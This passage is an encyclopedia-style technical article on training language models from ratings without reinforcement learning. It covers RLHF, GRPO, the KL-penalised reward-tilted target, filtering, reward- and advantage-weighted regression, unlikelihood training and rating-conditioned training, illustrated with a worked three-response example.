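# Reward-conditioned language modelling and direct preference objectives

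## Text that carries ratings, and what training on it aims at

Reward-conditioned language modelling and direct preference objectives train a language model on judgements about text without using reinforcement learning. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and writes by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. The judgements come from people, classifiers or ordinary programs. Reward-conditioned modelling puts them in the training text itself, typically as a label such as "good" or "bad" in front of a sentence. Direct preference objectives are losses computed from the probabilities the model gives to two answers, one judged better than the other. These methods are alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and most of them borrow its data,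 vocabulary or goal.

### The language-model loss

Models handle text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of a word. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of a large collection of documents. For one document $x$ of $T$ tokens the loss is

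$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. A later stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same loss to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, mostly written by people.

Minimising this loss amounts to matching a distribution. The distance of a distribution $p$ from another, $q$, is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero only when the two are equal. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that supervised fine-tuning has the same solutions as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the demonstrations to the model. Pretraining does the same with the whole collection of documents. The formula does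 not distinguish a careful explanation from a false one, so a model that fit perfectly would produce text in the same proportions as the collection, including its insults and errors.

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists what models pick up in this way: offensive language, falsehoods, social bias, and private details such as addresses, which they sometimes repeat word for word. Similarly, a model given badly written code to continue is likely to produce more bad code, even when its user wants good code, because such files usually continue that way.

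### What a rating looks like

Feedback can be as detailed as a score for each sentence. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a toxicity classifier on each sentence of their web documents and used the negative of the predicted probability of toxicity as the reward. They scored each line of Python files by the number of style guide violations per character. They also turned scores into labels, "good" above a threshold and "bad" below it. Human labellers can give scores and labels too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice. Written comments carry more information than scores or labels, but Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey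 of learning from rewards, that some learning algorithms need them converted into another form first.

The most common form of human feedback is the preference pair, two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and because comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Comparisons are still noisy. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler's team picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed in about 60% of cases, against 25% for random guessing.

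To compare these forms, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Before feedback training, the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response has the lowest reward. The mean reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70. If responses with a reward of at least 1 are labelled "good" and the rest "bad", B and C get the same label despite their different rewards. A single preference pair, C over A, shows that C is better than A but not by how much.

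Many noisy comparisons can recover the size of the gap between two rewards if we assume a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If C's reward is 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than A's, people under this model prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time, and the gaps can be calculated from those percentages.

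### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and changes that rule to increase the reward. Ouyang's team at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The result served as the fixed reference model that later training was meant to stay close to.

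The labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, using a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it outputs a single number. The loss on a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and dispreferred response $y_l$ is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, the negative log-likelihood of the label under Bradley–Terry. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it.

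In the last stage, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the policy. PPO needs another network, the critic, which predicts at each token how much reward to expect. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities, so moving the ratio more than a set distance from 1 in the favoured direction brings no further gain.

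Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, so the saving is considerable. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

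Suppose four samples in the example come out as A, A, B and C. Their rewards have mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.83, so each A gets an advantage of −0.90, B gets 0.30 and C gets 1.51. If all four were A, every advantage would be zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that, on problems with right and wrong answers, a group gives no reward signal when every sample succeeds or every sample fails.

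Standard RLHF also penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model. In Ziegler's version, the reward for a response becomes $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where the subtracted term averages to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between policy and reference. GRPO, as DeepSeek describes it, puts the penalty in the loss instead. The penalty keeps the output varied and the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. When the policy moves further away, it overoptimises, and the measured reward rises while true quality falls. In Ziegler's style experiments, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

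The results made the method standard. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the training run is complicated. PPO with a learned reward involves four networks (policy, reference, reward model and critic), and the policy has to generate new text throughout. Ziegler's team needed only 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks but 2 million sampled responses to train each policy. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that RLHF takes much more compute, data and time than simple instruction tuning. After ChatGPT, many papers offered limited fine-tuning as a less demanding approximation, but he judges that the later literature has repeatedly shown RLHF and related methods, among which he counts direct preference objectives, to be hard to dispense with.

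### Offline, online and on-policy

Offline training uses a fixed dataset. Online training repeatedly samples from the model being trained and has the new samples rated. On-policy data is text from the current version of that model. PPO and GRPO are only nearly on-policy because their samples come from a slightly older version of the model. The probability ratio in the update corrects for the difference.

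Ziegler's team used "online" and "offline" more narrowly, to describe how human labels were collected. Their policy always trained on its own samples, but in the offline runs people had compared only outputs of the original model, while in the online runs they kept judging new outputs as the policy trained. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time. Online collection made no clear difference for the style tasks. A reward model can thus become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on, and how much this matters depends on the task. Korbak's thesis makes a related argument for online training in the broader sense, which is that it targets the mistakes the model is making at that stage, and a dataset collected beforehand cannot.

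### The target: a reward-tilted distribution

The objective of RLHF has an exact solution, and the methods without a sampling loop can be judged against it. For one prompt, the objective is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

With beta at zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and good exploration, because the objective without a penalty does not reward variety.

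With a positive beta, both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution but does not sum to 1. Let $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

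The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the same derivation in its appendix, as the starting point for a loss on preference pairs. Recent work, such as *FestDPO* (2026), calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted distribution, meaning the reference model's distribution tilted towards high reward.

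For the three responses at beta = 1 the calculation is short:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 2.793 | 1.000 |

The mean reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, with a KL divergence of 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. Staying at the reference model would score 0.70. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39.

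B's probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292 even though its reward is above the reference model's average. A response becomes more likely only if its factor exp(reward/beta) exceeds $Z$, and B's factor is 2.718 while $Z$ is 2.793. The odds between two responses change by a factor that depends only on beta and the difference between their rewards. For C against A, that factor is $e^2$, which raises the odds from 0.4 to 2.96.

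Beta sets the strength of the tilt. At beta = 2 the probabilities are nearly equal (0.325, 0.322 and 0.353) and the mean reward is 1.03. At beta = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, the mean reward is 1.76, and the KL divergence is 0.92 nats.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/beta) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, since it degenerates without the KL term, while other ways of minimising a divergence work well. The equivalence is a theorem, but the claim about reinforcement learning is a judgement, and some recent practice does not fit it well. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a rule-based checker, leaves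 out the KL penalty, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory. Without the penalty, the tilted distribution is not the optimum. If the checker only marks answers right or wrong, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however little its answers vary. Clipping limits the size of each step but does not make the tilted distribution the optimum again.

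For methods that work from stored text, the Bayesian reading is useful mainly because it separates the choice of a target from the means of reaching it. The target is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because $Z$ sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than $10^{510}$ responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids this problem by minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is an average over the policy's own outputs, so it has to keep generating them. The language-model loss minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model, which is an average over stored text.

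Plain next-token training would be enough if the stored text followed the tilted distribution, but the text generally follows the habits of whoever or whatever wrote it. In the example, half the responses in a file sampled from the reference model would be A, while the target calls for A in 18% of cases and C in 53%. Only the ratings in the file can be used to close that gap. Methods without a sampling loop differ in whether they use the ratings to drop text, weight it, label it or compare it in pairs. How close can any of these methods bring a model to the target probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 without drawing or scoring new responses?

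## Filtering, weighting and penalising rated text

The most direct way to use stored ratings is to give each response a weight in the language-model loss. Suppose a file contains responses to one prompt in proportions $\mu(y)$, and response $y$ has a weight $w(y)$ that is never negative. The loss and its gradient are

$$L = -\sum_y \mu(y)\,w(y)\log\pi_\theta(y), \qquad \nabla L = -\sum_y \mu(y)\,w(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

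Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary loss on a file with the proportions

$$q(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,w(y')},$$

so a model that fit the weighted file perfectly would have exactly the probabilities $q$. The weights fix the target before any training takes place. Filtering, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression differ only in the weights they use. Unlikelihood training adds a separate penalty for bad text.

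### Filtering

Filtering gives a weight of 1 to text whose reward reaches a threshold and 0 to the rest. In their pretraining experiments, Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by the average reward of their sentences or lines. They discarded documents below a chosen percentile and repeated the others until the model had trained on the planned number of tokens. A toxic sentence can pass this filter if the rest of its document is harmless. Discarded text contributes nothing to the gradient, so the model cannot learn even grammar or facts unrelated to the fault from it.

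If we sample a file from the reference model in the running example and keep only responses with a reward of at least 1, the target distribution is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Its mean reward is 1.40, slightly more than the 1.35 of the tilted distribution at beta = 1. But its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.69 nats instead of 0.32, so the RLHF objective is 0.71, barely above the 0.70 for the unchanged reference model. Filtering removes A but leaves the odds between B and C at 3 to 2, even though C has twice the reward. The filtered target is the limit of the tilted distribution as beta shrinks to zero, when the reward is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad".

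### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression (RWR), which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007 for controlling robots, uses the weight $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reference model generated the file, $q$ is the reward-tilted distribution. With unlimited samples in the file and a perfect fit, RWR would bring the probabilities in the example to 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 without generating any new responses.

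The match depends on where the file came from, because RWR reweights the distribution that produced the text. If the file contained 80% A, 15% B and 5% C, the target probabilities at beta = 1 would be 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, with a mean reward of only 0.73. A response that never occurs in the file gets no weight at any beta.

RWR uses bad text only by imitating it less than good text. All the weights are positive, so each copy of A raises A's probability, but its weight is 1, compared with 7.4 for a copy of C. A still loses probability because the probabilities must sum to 1 and training pushes the others up more strongly. A language model computes its probabilities from unnormalised scores called logits. Starting from the reference model, the average gradient step changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to −0.90, −0.02 and +0.92.

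Another option is to use the reward itself as the weight and drop responses whose reward is not positive. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning. The target in the example is then 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C, but adding 1 to every reward would change it to 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. With exponential weights, the target would stay the same, because adding a constant to the rewards multiplies every weight by the same factor. Exponential weights are therefore safer with a reward model trained on comparisons, whose rewards include an arbitrary constant.

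### The cost of sharp weights

A small beta moves the target towards the best response but concentrates the loss on fewer samples. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, estimates how many equally weighted samples would give an equally precise average. For 100 samples in the reference proportions (50 A, 30 B and 20 C), it falls quickly:

| Beta | Weight of B | Weight of C | Target for C | Mean reward of target | Effective sample size |
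|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.353 | 1.03 | 85 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,026 | 0.990 | 1.99 | 20 |

At beta = 0.2 the model trains almost entirely on the 20 copies of C. The example understates this problem because C occurs 20 times, whereas long responses are nearly all different. If the file contained one more response, with a reward of 10, its weight at beta = 1 would be 22,026, compared with a total of 279 for the other 100, and the effective sample size would be about 1.

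*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) caps the weights because very large ones can make the gradients explode. A cap also changes the target distribution. With beta = 1 and a maximum weight of 5, the effective sample size rises from 57 to 69, but the target probabilities become 0.22, 0.35 and 0.43, and the target's mean reward drops from 1.35 to 1.22.

### Advantage-weighted regression

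The method of Peng and colleagues, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), subtracts a baseline from the reward before exponentiating:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-V(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The baseline $V(x)$ is a learned estimate of the average reward for the prompt $x$, fitted by least squares to the rewards in the data. The weights come from maximising the improvement over the policy that produced the data while keeping the average KL divergence from that policy below a limit. The solution has the tilted form, and fitting the network to this solution on stored data gives the weighted loss.

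For a single prompt, the baseline doesn't change the target distribution. It divides every weight by $e^{V(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when we normalise. In the example, with $V=0.70$, the weights become 0.50, 1.35 and 3.67, and the target is still 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Even a response with a negative advantage has a positive weight, so AWR, unlike PPO or GRPO, never directly lowers its probability.

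The baseline does change how much each prompt counts. If a second prompt has three responses with the same probabilities as before but rewards of 5, 6 and 7, it poses the same problem as the first. At beta = 1, RWR still gives it 148 times the total weight of the first, while AWR gives the two prompts equal weight. A model that could fit every prompt perfectly would reach the same targets either way, but a real network shares its parameters between prompts and trains for a limited time. Without a baseline, nearly all of its training would go toward the second prompt, where even the worst response scores well.

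Peng's team found the baseline crucial in simulated control tasks, where removing it alone noticeably reduced performance. The full method, AWR, reached a return of 9,136 on a running task called HalfCheetah, compared with 1,400 for RWR, although AWR also differed from RWR in reusing older data. The baseline's benefit does not seem to carry over automatically to text, since RWR and AWR did about equally poorly in Korbak's pretraining comparison.

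Korbak's version estimates a value at every token. As long as the estimate depends only on the preceding text, the argument about prompts applies to each prefix, and the target for the next token stays the same. Value estimation and next-token prediction share all the language model's parameters except a small output layer added for the value. The model must therefore learn to predict the reward of both good and bad text, which gives it a way to learn from bad text besides imitating it.

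Baselines have also returned in plain fine-tuning. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats fine-tuning on correct solutions as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, which gives every solution the same weight. It then replaces that baseline with the model's current probability of success on the prompt. A correct solution to a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one to a problem it solves 10% of the time gets 0.9. Here too, the relative weight of the prompts changes but the target for each prompt does not.

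### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, were trying to stop models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy was to penalise tokens that had already appeared in the context, with a term $-\log(1-p)$ for a token of probability $p$. The term is zero at $p=0$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Korbak's team instead applied it to every token of text rated below a threshold:

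$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{good}} \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{bad}} \log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient step on a bad token with probability $p$ lowers its logit in proportion to $\alpha p$, so the decrease shrinks as $p$ falls. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would instead lower the logit in proportion to $1-p$, which is largest when $p$ is already near zero. The reversed loss has no minimum, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that negative examples can make a model fail catastrophically.

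Unlikelihood is thus the only one of the four objectives that directly lowers the probability of bad text, but it does not indicate what should replace that text. The step raises the logit of every other token $i$, whether or not it would be a good continuation, in proportion to $\alpha p\,p_i/(1-p)$, where $p_i$ is that token's probability. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) reports that the token-level version does not work well, partly because it can make irrelevant tokens more likely.

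If each response in the example is a single token, unlikelihood training has the same target distribution as filtering. Lowering A's probability to zero reduces both terms of the loss, and fitting the good samples then gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. The value of $\alpha$ affects how the model approaches these probabilities during training, but not the probabilities themselves.

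The targets can differ when responses are longer. Suppose that A and B begin with the same token and C with another. The shared token then counts as bad in A and good in B. With $\alpha=1$, the best compromise gives it a probability of 0.3, so the target becomes 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. If A shared its first token with C instead, the target would be 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. The mean reward is 1.70 in the first case and 1.20 in the second, although the ratings are the same. Penalising every token of a bad passage also penalises its harmless words, as well as good text that starts the same way.

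### Filtering repeated on new samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples responses from the current model, rates them and fine-tunes on the good ones, usually for several rounds. RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) and ReST (Gulcehre et al., 2023) are examples. The procedure is no longer offline, but the training step is still ordinary fine-tuning on filtered text. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that nothing in the loss penalises divergence from the starting model, so only the limited number of training rounds restricts it.

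The example shows how much can depend on that number. With the threshold at 1, a second round changes nothing, because every new sample is already B or C. If we instead keep the best of four samples, the target after one round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, with a mean reward of 1.53. The RLHF objective at beta = 1 is then 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.03. After a second round, C has 97% of the probability and the mean reward is 1.97, but the objective has fallen to 0.50, which is lower than with no training.

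Repetition also helps with the problem of sharp weights. Two rounds of RWR at beta = 1, with new samples in between, lead to the same target as one round at beta = 0.5, but the effective sample size is 57 in the first round and 76 in the second, compared with 30 in the single round. New samples are useful even without negative examples, because training only on text that passed the filter keeps the model near the policy that produced it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* makes this point about all such objectives, noting that progress stalls until the model generates new samples. *Agent Q* nevertheless reported in 2024 that filter-and-retrain methods tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

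### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, ask what plain fine-tuning on filtered data achieves in reinforcement-learning terms. Their objective is the expected reward alone, without a KL penalty. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the unfiltered data, we can write that objective as an average over the data:

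$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right].$$

For any positive number $z$, $z \ge 1+\log z$, with equality only at $z=1$. Applying this to the probability ratio, with rewards that are never negative, gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right].$$

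If $R$ is 1 for text that passes the filter and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of the filtered text is the only part of the right-hand side that depends on the model. Fine-tuning on curated data therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that the inequality is well known in reinforcement learning. Their contribution is to apply it to fine-tuning large models.

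The bound is exact at the start of training, when the two policies are equal, and loosens as they diverge. How much the looseness harms the final policy depends on the reward. In the running example with "good" and "bad" labels, filtering ends with a policy that produces only good responses. The true objective is then 1, its maximum, so a tighter bound could not improve the policy, even though the current bound is 0.85.

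Qin and Springenberg give an example in which the looseness of the bound leads to a suboptimal policy. An agent chooses between two levers. The right one always pays 1, and the left one pays 1 half the time. The data come from pulling levers at random. Filtering keeps only the successes, two thirds of which come from the right lever, so the fine-tuned policy pulls that lever two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. Always pulling the right lever would earn 1, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the left-lever successes in the data.

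Their remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), multiplies each example's loss by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the model in training. The bound is exact when the model equals $q$, so it stays tight as training proceeds. In the lever problem, each full round of fitting halves the odds of pulling the left lever, from 1:1 to 1:2, then 1:4, approaching zero. Sampling from the current policy and filtering again would have the same effect. Information about failures enters through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which describes the data before filtering. Like exponential weights, the ratios $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ can vary enormously over long responses, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them.

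Qin and Springenberg tested iw-SFT by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 curated solutions to reasoning problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond it was 64.1% against 60.6%, and on the easier MATH500 there was almost no difference. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three more correct answers. Another model wrote the solutions, and since Qin and Springenberg did not have its weights, they used the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ratios therefore measured how far training had already raised a solution's probability, which is not the correction the derivation calls for. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduces a rival method, reports that iw-SFT trained in a similar way to that method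 but ended somewhat behind it.

In a second proposal from 2025, *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues rewrite the fine-tuning gradient as an average over the model's own samples, in which a sample earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ if it matches the demonstration and zero otherwise. They attribute unstable updates and poor generalisation to the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y)$, which is very large when the demonstration is unlikely under the model. Their dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 21.3% before training, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after DFT.

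The gains are large, but DFT also changes the objective. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, it maximises the average probability of the stored text instead of the average log-probability, and the optimum is to choose the most common option every time. On the filtered file in the example, with 60% B and 40% C, the optimum would be to always answer B, which would lower the mean reward from 1.40 to 1. On a mathematics test, where one correct solution is as good as another, this concentration may well help. Wu's team also sampled answers from the models' unsharpened probabilities, which favours a method that has already made them sharper.

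## Conditioning on the rating

Filtering and weighting settle before training how much each text counts. Conditional training gives every text the same weight and puts its rating into the input instead. A control token for "good" or "bad" goes in front of the text, and the model trains on the result with the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is the token for the rating of $y$. When we use the model, we supply the "good" token ourselves and let the model write what follows.

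Korbak and colleagues placed a token before every sentence or line of their pretraining documents. They found that this worked substantially better than one token per document, which had been the usual practice. With a token per sentence, a single toxic sentence in a harmless article gets its own "bad" token, whereas with one token per document it would be labelled good along with the rest.

### The target distribution

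Suppose the reference model wrote the responses in the file, and a response $y$ receives the label "good" with probability $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Bayes' rule gives the share of each response among those with that label:

$$p(y\mid x,\text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)}, \qquad p(\text{good}\mid x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y').$$

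A model that fits the file perfectly reproduces these shares when it receives the "good" token. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the reward $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ and $\beta = 1$. This follows from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution, where the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ and the normalising sum $Z$ becomes $p(\text{good}\mid x)$.

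Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is Bayesian inference, with the exponentiated reward standing in for evidence. Here the evidence is the label, which is actually observed, and $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ is its likelihood. The mathematics is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to work on control as inference and notes that the same proof justifies variational inference in general. The equivalence concerns the optimum, but training runs often stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

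In the running example, a threshold of 1 makes A bad and B and C good, so $p(\text{good}\mid x)=0.5$ and the target is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. This is exactly the target of filtering. If labels are noisy, as human labels usually are, the target changes:

| How responses get the label "good" | Chance for A, B, C | Target for A, B, C | Mean reward | RLHF objective at beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
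| Reward of at least 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| Reward of 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| A person compares the response with B | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.31, 0.35, 0.34 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| By chance, with probability exp(reward − 2) | 0.14, 0.37, 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

The third row assumes a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model and calls a response good if it seems better than B. These labels are often wrong about which response is better, yet they lead to a better RLHF objective than the clean threshold, because C is still labelled good more often than B, and A is sometimes labelled good too. The last row matches the reward-tilted distribution exactly. Anyone with stored numerical rewards could produce such labels by drawing a random number for each response. Filtering with the same random labels would have the same targets.

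When a program checks answers with certainty, the reward $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ is zero for correct answers and minus infinity for wrong ones. Luo and colleagues point out that the conditional distribution then also maximises the success rate without a KL penalty. Of all the policies that are always right, it is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence, because correct answers keep their original relative probabilities.

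### What the bad text contributes

If the targets are the same, the reason for keeping bad text must come from how a real network learns. The two labels share nearly all of the model's parameters, so a badly written Python file still helps the model learn Python. Korbak and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping such text, and add that a less diverse training set can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. The drawback is that a conditional model, unlike a filtered one, trains on A. If it uses the label only partially, some of A's probability leaks into its "good" outputs.

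The label also avoids the damage that unlikelihood training does to shared words. At each step, the ideal model multiplies the ordinary probability of the next token by a ratio:

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},\text{good}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x,y_{\le t})}{p(\text{good}\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio compares the chance of a good outcome after the token with the chance before it. Suppose again that A and B begin with the same token and C with another. The shared token has probability 0.8. Of the responses that start with it, 0.375 are good, compared with 0.5 of all responses, so its new probability is 0.8 × 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.6. After the shared token, the response is certain to be B. The target is therefore still 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, while unlikelihood training gave 0.3 and 0.7.

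Graded ratings add a choice that filtering does not offer. If the file uses a separate token for each reward, we can ask for a 2, for a 1, or for a mixture, without training again. One mixture is of particular interest. Let $p(k\mid x)$ be the frequency of rating $k$ for the prompt. If we draw $k$ with probability proportional to $p(k\mid x)\,e^{k/\beta}$ and then generate under that token, the ideal model samples from the reward-tilted distribution:

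$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \sum_k \frac{p(k\mid x)\,e^{k/\beta}}{Z}\; p(y\mid x,k).$$

In the example, this means asking for a rating of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 at beta = 1, or 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801 at beta = 0.5. Beta can therefore be set when the model is used. The procedure needs an estimate of $p(k\mid x)$, which the model can learn if the loss also covers the rating tokens. Most published methods simply ask for the top rating every time. In the example, this always gives C and lowers the RLHF objective to 0.39.

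### Instructions, guidance and predicted ratings

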